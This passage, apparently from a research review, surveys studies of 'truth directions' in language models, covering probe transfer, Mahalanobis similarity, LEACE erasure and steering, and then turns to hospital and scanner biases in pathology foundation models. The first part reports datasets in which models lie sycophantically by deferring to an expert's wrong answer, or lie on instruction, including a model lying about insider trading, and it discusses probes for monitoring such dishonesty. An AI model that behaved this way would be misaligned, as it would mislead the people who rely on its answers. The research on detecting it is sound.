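Marks and Tegmark argued for a shared direction in 2023. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that the pair found truth directions that carried over to other topics and sentence structures. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that an earlier kind of probe failed on statements containing "not". In 2024, Bürger and colleagues traced such failures to two directions. One separates true from false statements whatever their form. The other does too, but reverses when a statement contains "not". A probe trained only on statements without "not" can't distinguish the two directions.

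Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that each task has its own direction. They collected language models' answers to seven question sets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. For each set, they trained a linear probe to predict whether the model's answer was correct. The probes transferred between general-knowledge sets but mostly failed elsewhere. In the main experiment, on Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. When the researchers pushed the probes to use few coordinates, most pairs had less than 15% overlap in the coordinates they used.

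Training on six sets and testing on the seventh didn't solve the problem, even with a more flexible, nonlinear probe. The researchers also used the seventh set's labels to find the best proportions for combining the six probes, but the combined probe still did worse on that set than a probe trained on it.

"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for some of these results. A cosine of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees, whereas two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Two probes can therefore be far from identical and still be much more similar than two random directions.

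### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, proposed that general and specific directions coexist. They tested five types of truth: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical, fictional (Frodo carried the Ring) and ethical. They also built two datasets of what they counted as lies:

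- **Sycophantic lying.** The model answered a multiple-choice science question, then answered it again after a supposed expert had endorsed one of the options. If it switched to the expert's choice, the new answer counted as a lie. In the comparison cases, the expert endorsed the model's original answer and the model kept it.
- **Expectation-inverted lying.** A prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then went against the instructions, so it counted as the lie.

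On Llama-3.3-70B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any one of the five truth types transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two lying datasets. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones. But a single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each one as the best individual probe.

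True statements count as lies in the inverted dataset, so a probe that always tracked literal truth would score near 0 on it, and one that tracked compliance with the instructions would score near 1. The probes trained on the five truth types scored 0.55, which suggests that they tracked neither consistently. The joint probe separates statements by the researchers' definition of honesty, so "truth" may be the wrong name for its direction.

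The sycophancy labels are also debatable, since a person who defers to an expert isn't necessarily lying. The model deferred more often when it was less confident, which is consistent with sincere deference. However, Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only cases where the model had been fairly confident, and when they kept only cases where its first answer was correct.

The evidence from transfer among the truth types has a possible flaw too. Some false statements in the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional sets were true ones with "not" added, so "not" could have served as a clue to falsehood in all four. The researchers also used other kinds of falsehood to reduce this risk. Transfer to the ethical set, which came from a different source, is better evidence of a shared direction.

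### What failed transfer leaves open

A general direction can exist even if no probe trained on a single domain finds it. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. Among factual statements, true ones are at (1, 3) and false ones at (−1, −3). Among answers to the supposed expert, honest ones are at (1, −3) and dishonest ones at (−1, 3). A probe based on the difference between the averages of the true and false factual statements has weights proportional to (1, 3). It scores honest answers 1 − 9 = −8 and dishonest ones +8, so it misclassifies them all. But the first coordinate alone separates both datasets perfectly.

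A joint probe can succeed on two domains even if they have no truth signal in common. Suppose that factual statements differ only in the first coordinate, with false ones at (−1, 0) and true ones at (1, 0), while answers to the expert differ only in the second, with false ones at (0, −1) and true ones at (0, 1). The separate probes have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and score 0.5 on each other's data, but a joint probe with weights (1, 1) is perfect on both. Azizian and colleagues found something like this in practice when one probe trained on all seven question sets worked about as well as the sum of seven separate probes.

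A shared direction should also work on a domain left out of training, whereas a sum of separate directions, one for each training domain, should not. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every domain they tested it on, so its success on sycophancy doesn't show that sycophancy and factual error share a direction. The evidence from held-out domains is mixed. Azizian and colleagues' probes did badly on the held-out seventh set, but Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer.

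Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found the same contrast between separate and joint training. Probes trained on one question-answering dataset had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on others. Joint training raised them to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension of the embedding equal weight, even those in which the target data barely vary. To correct for this, Ying and colleagues used Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For probes with weights a and b, and target embeddings with covariance matrix Σ, it is

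cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb)).

The Mahalanobis cosine between two probes is the correlation between their scores on the target data. Suppose a = (1, 5) and b = (1, −5), and the target embeddings have variance 1 in the first coordinate and 0.001 in the second, with no correlation between them. The ordinary cosine is −0.92, so the probes look nearly opposite. The Mahalanobis cosine is 0.95, because the coordinate on which the probes disagree hardly varies in the target data.

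For each pair of datasets, the researchers compared a probe trained on the first with a reference probe trained on the second. The Mahalanobis similarity between the two probes predicted the first probe's AUROC on the second dataset with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. This makes sense because the reference probe learned from the second dataset's labels, so a probe whose scores correlate strongly with the reference probe's will usually get the same cases right.

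In a follow-up, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explained why the relationship is almost a straight line. Let s be the gap between the probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the spread within each class. If the classes are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the best possible probe separates the classes widely, the Mahalanobis similarity is close to s/√(4 + s²). The two curves flatten at similar rates:

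| s | AUROC | Mahalanobis similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Across 24 datasets and three models, R² was at least 0.93 in every condition, while the ordinary cosine's R² fell as low as 0.06. For the original model and layer, the follow-up reports an R² of 0.44 for the ordinary cosine instead of 0.56. The relationship was weaker when the reference probe used only the difference between class averages, and in simulations with very unequal classes.

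Calculating the similarity requires a probe trained on labelled target data. Anyone with those labels could measure the old probe's AUROC directly, so the method is more useful for understanding a transfer failure than for predicting one. It also shows that a low ordinary cosine similarity, like those Azizian and colleagues report, is weak evidence that two probes detect different things.

### Separating general from specific directions

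Ying and colleagues looked for the different kinds of direction by erasing information. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is the repeated fitting and removal of probe directions that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, needs only one step and changes the embeddings as little as possible. For a property with two values, let δ be the difference between the class averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance. LEACE replaces each embedding x with

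x′ = x − δ · wᵀ(x − μ) / (wᵀδ), where w = Σ⁻¹δ.

It measures the property along w, as a linear probe would, and subtracts it along δ, the direction in which the property moves the embedding. Both classes then have the same average embedding, so a trained linear probe does no better than a constant guess.

The earlier example of a probe that cancels noise shows the difference. If p is the property and n is the noise, the embedding is roughly (p + n, n), the probe's weights are roughly (1, −1), and δ points along (1, 0). LEACE turns the embedding into (n, n), which removes the property completely. One round of INLP gives (p/2 + n, p/2 + n), which still contains some of the property, and a second round could delete everything, including the noise.

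INLP is nevertheless useful for finding several directions at right angles to one another. Ying and colleagues used it in stages:

1. Train a probe on all domains, save its direction and remove it from the embeddings. Repeat to find more general directions.
2. Do the same for groups of domains, to find and remove directions that only some domains share.
3. Train probes on what remains, one domain at a time.

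The first five general directions were accurate in every domain. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test in which a model lies about insider trading. Most directions from the last stage were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere. This shows that the embeddings also contain domain-specific information about the labels, but some of it could be a quirk of the dataset, such as a word that appears more often in false statements.

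The researchers then used LEACE to erase one truth type at a time and retrained the probes. Performance on the erased type fell to chance, while the other probes still worked on their own domains. If all the truth types had relied on one direction, erasing it would have lowered performance on all of them. The retrained probes still transferred to some domains but failed on others, so some directions seem to be shared by only some of the truth types.

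### Does the model use these directions?

Probes and erasure show where truth is encoded. Ying and colleagues used steering to test which directions affect the output. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how much steering changed log P(correct) − log P(wrong).

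Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduced those odds by about 7%. The changes were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. The effective domain-specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

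Pushing along the general direction changes the model's output but, despite the direction's name, doesn't make the model more truthful. Ying and colleagues propose that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and that the causal effects come only from those individual directions. They also point out that it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while the test contained only factual questions. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm, which supports this second explanation.

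As in the noise-cancelling example, steering along a probe's weights may also have changed unrelated features. The effects were too small to change answers reliably, so the experiment only modestly supports the conclusion that general directions are better for monitoring a model than for controlling it.

Cho and colleagues reported a larger effect in Qwen2-7B, where steering along a correctness direction shifted the rate of hallucinations (confident false answers) by 9.1 percentage points. They also found that erasing the correctness signal reduced a probe's performance to chance, which they interpret as evidence that the signal is necessary. This result shows that the probe depends on the signal, but showing that the model does too would require measuring the model's answers after the erasure.

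### Base models and chat models

The model can change as well as the data. A base model is trained only to predict text, while a chat model is trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 for the chat versions. The two Qwen models they compared showed the same pattern, but only when they penalized large probe weights more heavily.

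Further training seems to have moved sycophancy away from other kinds of falsehood. The researchers suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they didn't test whether reversing the change would make a model less sycophantic. Developers who reuse a truth probe after further training should check it again, even if the kind of text hasn't changed.

### When the wording becomes unfamiliar

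Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether probes can still tell true statements from false ones when the statements look unusual. They added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda, inserted negations, or translated the text into French and Spanish. They trained a new probe on each altered version, so a low score couldn't be due to a probe failing to transfer from the original statements.

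Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form. Performance fell as the text became less predictable to the model, as it did with other datasets and models. Translating the statements lowered performance more than the effect on predictability would suggest. Negating them barely lowered the performance of a nonlinear probe, which suggests that earlier failures on negated statements came from the trained probes rather than from missing information.

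A probe's score can fall even when the model's representation hasn't got worse. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's score with a floor, the score that simple inputs already achieve, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. In an experiment where both were known, a change in the data lowered the probe's R² from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered slightly more of the gap between floor and ceiling than before, 82% rather than 78%.

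The same problem could affect Haller and colleagues' results. A typo can obscure the name that makes a statement true, and a machine translation can change the statement's meaning. The Yoda sentences are better evidence because rearranging words usually preserves the information.

### Which disagreements come from the design?

More capable models seem to represent truth more consistently across ordinary and negated statements. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. However, any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, counted as success, and the models differ in more than capability.

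Haller and colleagues found almost the opposite. Their nonlinear probe's performance fell fastest on Llama 3.1 70B as wording became unfamiliar. These results can both be right, because a large model could represent negated and ordinary statements in the same way while still depending on clean, familiar text.

The choice of layer explains some of the other differences. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on ordinary statements scored close to 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but transferred well in the middle layers. Bao and colleagues used layers 12 and 13 in the same family of models, near the point where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong. A later layer might have given better transfer. Ying and colleagues chose the layer with the best transfer among their truth types, while Azizian and colleagues used the last layer and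 one about three quarters of the way through.

The task and the prompt also affect how well a truth probe transfers. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements that required counting among five cities, while a probe trained on the counting task scored 0.82. Asking the model whether a statement was correct made the probe directions for simple facts almost orthogonal to those found without the question. The question also improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts, so a change in direction needn't mean worse generalization.

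The studies also differ in what the probe classifies. Ying and colleagues mostly used statements the model had not written, while Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers. A model often gives a wrong answer because the question is hard, so a probe for correct answers may partly detect difficulty. Signs of difficulty could easily differ between maths and history questions, even if the model represented truth the same way in both.

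Such a probe can also rely on accidental clues, such as the length of an answer. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to prevent this by adding "True" or "False" to each answer and training the probe to predict whether the added word was right. They balanced the combinations so that neither the answer nor the added word alone predicted the label. On Gemma-2-2B, this barely changed the AUROC on test questions from the training dataset (0.76, against 0.77 for ordinary labels), but raised it from 0.65 to 0.74 on one new dataset and from 0.54 to 0.65 on another. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the change in labels may not explain all of the improvement.

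Nonlinear probes usually did better than linear ones in that study, but correctness itself may still be represented linearly. If the embedding held correctness and the added word along two separate directions, detecting whether they agreed would require a nonlinear probe.

Some statements don't fit on a true–false axis. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) included statements about invented places and diseases. They found that models encode "neither true nor false" as a distinct signal and don't encode truth and falsehood as exact opposites. A two-way probe still gives such statements a score, so its score for a claim about an unfamiliar name may not indicate whether the model represents the claim as true.

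These differences explain much of the disagreement, but it is still unclear whether a probe trained on enough domains would work on a new one. A more direct test would be to repeat Ying and colleagues' joint training without sycophantic lying, then test the probe on sycophantic lying.

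## How much of a tissue-image embedding describes the hospital?

A linear classifier can usually identify the hospital from a tissue-image embedding at least about 90% of the time. In some encoders, the hospital affects the embedding more than whether the tissue is tumour or normal. How much harm this causes depends largely on whether hospital and diagnosis were correlated in the data used to train the prediction head.

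Domain boundaries are easier to identify in pathology than in research on truth probes, where researchers can disagree about them. Every slide comes from a known source, and a laboratory can scan the same slide on two machines to see what changes.

### How laboratories leave a signature

To make a slide, a technician preserves a piece of tissue, cuts a section a few micrometres thick and stains it. The usual stains, hematoxylin and eosin, turn cell nuclei purple and most other material pink. A scanner then digitizes the slide. Laboratories differ in how they preserve, cut and stain tissue, and scanners differ in their optics, resolution and image-processing software. These differences are medically irrelevant, but they all affect the image.

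A pathology foundation model is an encoder trained on a large collection of these images, mostly without labels. Whole-slide images contain billions of pixels, so developers cut each slide into small square patches and embed each patch separately. A head can classify single patches from these embeddings. To classify whole slides, developers also train an aggregator, a small network that combines a slide's patch embeddings into one embedding.

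Training without labels encourages the encoder to capture anything that varies regularly between images, including the stain and the scanner. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, isolated the scanner's contribution using slides that a Norwegian laboratory had scanned on five machines. All five scanned the same tissue, so differences between patients couldn't reveal which scanner was used. They trained a linear classifier on slides from one clinical trial and tested it on slides from another. Across eight encoders, it identified the scanner with 98.6% to 100% accuracy.

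Part of what researchers call a hospital signature is a scanner signature. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted the Phikon-v2 encoder's embeddings of Camelyon lymph-node images. Embeddings from three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed a single cluster, while those from each of two hospitals with other scanners formed a separate cluster.

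Scanner differences probably don't fully explain why tissue-image embeddings differ between hospitals. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public collection of tissue from more than 140 institutions. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), a central programme digitized its slides, yet classifiers can still tell its sites apart.

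### Two indices with the same name

A probe can show that an embedding encodes the hospital, but not whether the hospital matters more than the biology. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a robustness index to measure this. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings. They divided the total number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the total number from the same medical centre. The index is above 1 if neighbours share the patch's cancer type more often than its medical centre.

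PathoROB, a later benchmark, uses the same name for a different formula. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, write it as

index = SO / (SO + OS).

SO counts a patch's neighbours that have the same class but come from other hospitals, and OS counts those that have another class but come from the same hospital. Neighbours that match the patch in both class and hospital, or in neither, don't count. The index runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means SO and OS are equal.

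Suppose a patch shows a tumour from hospital A. Its ten nearest neighbours under three encoders might be:

| Encoder | Tumour, A | Tumour, elsewhere (SO) | Normal, A (OS) | Normal, elsewhere | 2025 index | PathoROB index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Q | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8/6 = 1.33 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| R | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10/9 = 1.11 | 1/1 = 1 |

Scores on the 2025 index and the PathoROB index can't be compared directly. For the same set of neighbours, the 2025 index is above 1 exactly when the PathoROB index is above 0.5, but the two can rank encoders differently, as they do with Q and R. Encoder R gets a perfect PathoROB score from a single neighbour, even though nine of the ten neighbours come from hospital A.

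### Ten encoders and 2,000 patches

de Jong and colleagues tested ten encoders on 2,000 TCGA patches showing breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach cancer. The patches came from five contributing centres, not all of which are hospitals. Only one encoder, Virchow2, had an index above 1 on the 2025 scale, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

A linear classifier on Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. Always guessing the most common answer would score 25% on either task. Virchow2 has an index above 1, but the classifier still identified the centre from its embeddings with 95.7% accuracy, so an index above 1 doesn't mean that the embeddings contain no information about the centre.

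Phikon-v2's 83% accuracy in predicting cancer type was among the highest, but the hospital signature may have contributed, because not every centre supplied every cancer. The Greater Poland Cancer Centre, for example, supplied no liver or lung cancers, so a classifier that recognized its slides could rule out two of the five cancer types. De Jong and colleagues themselves question whether such accuracy would carry over to new centres.

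To connect the signature to particular mistakes, they used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common class among its neighbours. When it misclassifies a patch, the error comes from the neighbours with the wrong class. Such a neighbour is called a same-centre confounder if it comes from the same centre as the patch.

The researchers limited this test to breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied images. If the centre had no effect on the embedding, about one in five misleading neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. The share was higher than that for every encoder, and with Phikon-v2 the closest misleading neighbours came from the patch's own centre more than 95% of the time.

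A nearest-neighbour classifier has to use the whole embedding, but a linear head can learn to give little weight to the directions that encode the hospital. De Jong and colleagues therefore also tested logistic regression. It made more errors on the patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier often got wrong because of their hospital. This suggests that the hospital signature also causes errors in linear heads, although some of those patches may just be hard to classify.

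### PathoROB and the harm downstream

In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026), Kömen, de Jong and colleagues extended this work into PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. All 20 encoders tested had robustness deficits, though some had much smaller ones than others. BIFOLD, one of the institutes behind the benchmark, reports that the hospital could be identified from the encoders' features with 88–98% accuracy. Larger encoders trained on more varied data and encoders trained on both images and text did best.

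The journal version, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), also tests the effects on patch and slide classification, retrieval of similar cases and clustering. It reports that encoders with poor robustness can cause major diagnostic errors. BIFOLD describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. The printed marks on the COVID-19 X-rays caused the same kind of mistake.

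Grisi and colleagues tested whether PathoROB's index predicts this harm. They trained linear heads for 20 encoders on data in which hospital and class were increasingly correlated, and measured how much performance each head lost. Heads on encoders with a higher index lost less, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 on three datasets when the test images came from the training hospitals. However, a much simpler measure, a nearest-neighbour probe's accuracy at identifying the hospital, ranked the encoders almost identically. On Camelyon, encoders with a higher index had lower probe accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.95.

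The index also has the problem that encoder R illustrates. On Camelyon, only 10% to 46% of patches, depending on the encoder, had any neighbour that counted towards the score. Two encoders' scores may therefore describe different patches. To include every patch, Grisi and colleagues search outwards for the five nearest neighbours of each relevant type and calculate a margin,

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO),

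where d is the average distance to neighbours of that type. The margin is positive if tissue of the same class from other hospitals is closer than tissue of another class from the same hospital. Virchow2 had a median margin of 0.20, but the margin was zero or negative for 12.9% of its patches. For an encoder called Hibou-L, the figure was 99.3%.

DINOv2, trained on ordinary photographs, had a higher median margin (0.05) than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, but it was slightly worse than all of them at recognizing tumours. A developer who chose an encoder by its margin alone could give up useful biological information.

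### Raising the correlation in steps

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested how far the signature affects diagnoses of whole slides. They combined six encoders, four datasets and two aggregators, which gave 48 settings. Each dataset had two diagnoses and slides from two centres. They measured the correlation between centre and diagnosis with Cramér's V, which for a two-by-two table is

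V = √(χ²/M), with χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E.

M is the number of training slides, O is the number in each cell of the table, and E is the number expected in that cell if centre and diagnosis were unrelated. Suppose hospitals A and B supply 100 slides each, and half of all the slides show tumours. If 75 of the tumour slides come from A and 25 from B, every cell differs from its expected 50 by 25. Then χ² = 4 × 25²/50 = 50 and V = √(50/200) = 0.5. If all the tumour slides come from A, V is 1.

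Carretero and colleagues trained models at V = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, using the same number of slides each time. The test slides had no correlation between centre and diagnosis, so a model that relied on the centre would do worse. Across encoders and datasets, accuracy fell as V rose, which shows that the signature can affect a diagnosis even after an aggregator has combined many patches.

Their summary score is the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V. A model with accuracies of 90%, 88%, 85%, 78% and 60% scores 81.5, while one that stays at 82% scores 82. The score therefore combines accuracy with robustness, and a low value doesn't show which is lacking.

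KEEP, an encoder trained with text, had one of the embeddings least dominated by the centre, and its summary scores on the TCGA breast and lung data were among the best. But with one aggregator it scored only 54.8 on CAMELYON16, another set of lymph-node slides, where Virchow2 scored 65.5. An encoder's robustness index is therefore an imperfect guide to how well a model built on it will do on a particular task.

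### Correcting embeddings with ComBat

The researchers also tried to remove the signature from finished embeddings with ComBat, a method Johnson and colleagues published in 2007 for gene-expression data. ComBat estimates how each centre shifts and stretches each coordinate of the embedding, then reverses both effects.

Correcting for the hospital is difficult when hospital and diagnosis are correlated. Suppose a tumour adds 1 to some coordinate of the embedding and hospital B's scanner adds 2. If half of each hospital's slides show tumours, the hospital averages differ by 2, and subtracting this difference removes only the scanner's effect. If 75% of B's slides and 25% of A's show tumours, the averages differ by 2.5, so the correction subtracts 0.5 too much. If all of B's slides and none of A's show tumours, the correction removes the tumour's effect completely. ComBat can take known diagnoses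 into account, which helps in the second case but not in the third, where the data contain no information about how much of the difference comes from the scanner.

ComBat lowered the summary score in 34 of the 48 settings and raised it in 14, with an average change of −0.63 points. The result depended heavily on the dataset:

| Dataset | Score raised | Score lowered |
|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 (lymph nodes) | 9 | 3 |
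| AI4SKIN (skin) | 2 | 10 |
| TCGA lung cancer | 2 | 10 |
| TCGA breast cancer | 1 | 11 |

The changes ranged from a gain of 7.8 points on CAMELYON16 to a loss of 8.5 on TCGA breast cancer. Carretero and colleagues suggest that ComBat may discard information that helps distinguish the diagnoses. The summary scores alone aren't enough to confirm this, because they could also fall if the correction left the shortcut in place and added noise.

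BIFOLD is more positive about correcting finished embeddings, reporting that this can substantially reduce hospital-driven errors. The studies used different tasks and data, and some of Carretero and colleagues' datasets were very small, with only 204 slides for breast cancer. Their results don't rule out ComBat, but a developer would need to test it on each new task.

### Retraining the encoder on matched scans

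Another approach is to change the encoder so that it responds less to stains and scanners in the first place. SPECTRA, the method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias*, uses slides of 46 human tissue types that a laboratory had stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. Software aligned the images, so each patch has a counterpart for every combination of stain and scanner. A training step works like this:

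1. Choose two combinations and 900 locations in the tissue.
2. Take a patch from the first combination and compare its embedding with those of all 900 patches from the second.
3. Adjust the encoder to make the matching patch more similar to the original and the other 899 less similar.

If s_ij is the similarity between patch i and candidate j, the loss for patch i is, leaving out some extra weights,

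−log [exp(s_ii/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s_ij/τ)],

where τ is a constant. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so recognizing these doesn't help to find the match. The encoder has to rely on the tissue. Training changes only small add-on matrices, which amount to less than 5% of the encoder's size, and requires no diagnoses.

Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten encoders with their own recipe, but SPECTRA's developers note that the preprint had no method section as of September 2026. The two approaches led to similar scores on PathoROB's 0-to-1 scale:

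| Encoder | Original | Filiot and colleagues | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

SPECTRA's developers used this index to decide when to stop training, so its rise isn't independent evidence of success. Results on other tests are more convincing. Average scores for predicting gene activity and for classifying slides from a separate cancer collection rose for all seven encoders, although some gains were tiny.

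Filiot and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed how Phikon-v2's embeddings group together. Before fine-tuning, automatic clusters of the Camelyon embeddings partly matched the hospitals (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and didn't match tumour status at all. Afterwards, the clusters scored 0.01 for hospital and 0.67 for tumour status, even though the fine-tuning data included none of these hospitals.

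This shows that hospital differences no longer dominate the embedding, but they may still be recoverable from it. Virchow2 had a fairly high index before fine-tuning, and classifiers could still identify the hospital from its embeddings. Training on matched slides also can't make an encoder ignore differences that the slides don't contain. SPECTRA's matched slides came from a single institution, so they contain little information about how hospitals differ in surgery or tissue preservation.

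Fine-tuning may also remove some biological information. Scores on TCGA-uniform, a cancer classification test, fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. SPECTRA's developers say the encoders may have lost either useful biological information or a shortcut. A shortcut is plausible because each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one cancer type, so recognizing the site can reveal the cancer type.

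One of their other results makes the shortcut explanation more likely. On PathoROB's TCGA images, which balance classes across centres, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier changed by between −1.5 and +0.9 points. If fine-tuning had removed a lot of biological information, accuracy should have fallen there as well. The two tests use different classes, so this isn't conclusive. There is also reason to expect some loss, because patches with different stains come from neighbouring sections that don't contain exactly the same cells, and training to match them could teach the encoder to ignore real differences.

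In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a similar add-on using strongly altered images. They report fewer signs of dataset-specific information, but say only that the features may be more robust.

Filiot and colleagues argue that corrections to finished embeddings, such as ComBat, aren't deep enough. In one encoder, changing the scanner seemed mostly to shift all the embeddings together, which a simple subtraction might fix. But after fine-tuning, the encoder matched patches across scanners about eight layers earlier, and more accurately at the final layer. This shows that fine-tuning changes the encoder throughout, but it is only indirect evidence against simpler corrections, because the experiment didn't compare the fine-tuned encoder with a corrected embedding.

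### Training the head to ignore the scanner

Henriksen and colleagues kept the encoder unchanged and added two penalties to the usual training loss of the network that turns patch embeddings into a prediction for the slide. The first applies when scans of the same section get different predictions. The second encourages the network's internal embeddings of the same spot to be similar across scanners and different from those of other patients.

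They tested the method on survival after colorectal cancer, using two slides from each of 2,875 patients, one prepared by a British laboratory and the other by a Norwegian laboratory. With ordinary training, a patient's images received the same classification about 75% of the time with Hibou-L, 82% with Phikon-v2 and 85% to 91% with the other six encoders. With the penalties, agreement rose for Hibou-L and Phikon-v2 and exceeded 93% for the other six.

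Accuracy improved along with consistency, which matters because a model that gave every patient the same prediction would be perfectly consistent. The ranking of patients by survival improved significantly for every encoder except Virchow2. Virchow2's AUROC for predicting whether an early cancer had spread to the lymph nodes rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

This method trains the later network not to use the signature, much as last-layer retraining reduced the weight on backgrounds. The signature remains in the encoder's embedding, where a linear classifier can still identify the scanner almost perfectly. The advantage is that the embedding also keeps all its biological information, which a head for another task can still use. However, each new head needs its own robust training, with scans of the same slides from several machines.

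The head itself can still lose useful information. Small penalties improved both consistency and accuracy, but very large ones lowered accuracy. The best penalty strength varied from 7.5 to 150 depending on the encoder and task, so developers would usually need separate data to choose it.

### Putting the tissue into words

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, tried to keep the signature out by passing the image through a written description. Their method, GLMP, has four steps:

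1. Use Virchow2 to group similar patches within a slide.
2. Ask Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that accepts images, to describe the biology of each group and leave out stain colour and brightness.
3. Turn each description into an embedding with a text encoder.
4. Give each patch a weighted average of these embeddings, based on how similar it is to each group.

On CAMELYON16 images from two hospitals, a linear probe identified the hospital from GLMP's embeddings with 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With embeddings from Virchow2 and the other pathology encoders, its accuracy was nearly 100%. When the researchers also asked Gemini to describe the staining, the hospital became much easier to identify from GLMP's embeddings. This is good evidence that the original instructions to Gemini keep much of the hospital's signature out of the embeddings.

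They also trained heads on normal tissue from one hospital and tumours from the other, then tested them on the reverse. With the ordinary encoders, AUROC fell almost to zero, so the heads ranked nearly every normal patch above every tumour. Standardizing the stain colours helped but didn't solve the problem. GLMP's AUROC stayed nearly perfect. On TCGA lung cancer, it fell too, but GLMP was the only method to stay above 0.5.

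GLMP's embedding lacks any visual detail that Gemini's description leaves out. This may be why some ordinary encoders were more accurate than GLMP when the training and test slides came from the same lung-cancer institutions, though the institutions' signatures could also have helped them. Results also depend on the quality of the description. With the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash, accuracy at recognizing tumours on CAMELYON16 fell from 91% to 74%.

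The comparison with other encoders isn't entirely even, because GLMP describes patches in groups while an ordinary encoder processes one patch at a time. When Zhang and colleagues used Gemini to classify tissue directly, it was right 86% of the time with groups and 70% with single patches. Some of GLMP's accuracy advantage may therefore come from the extra context rather than from the use of language.

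### When the hospital is worth knowing

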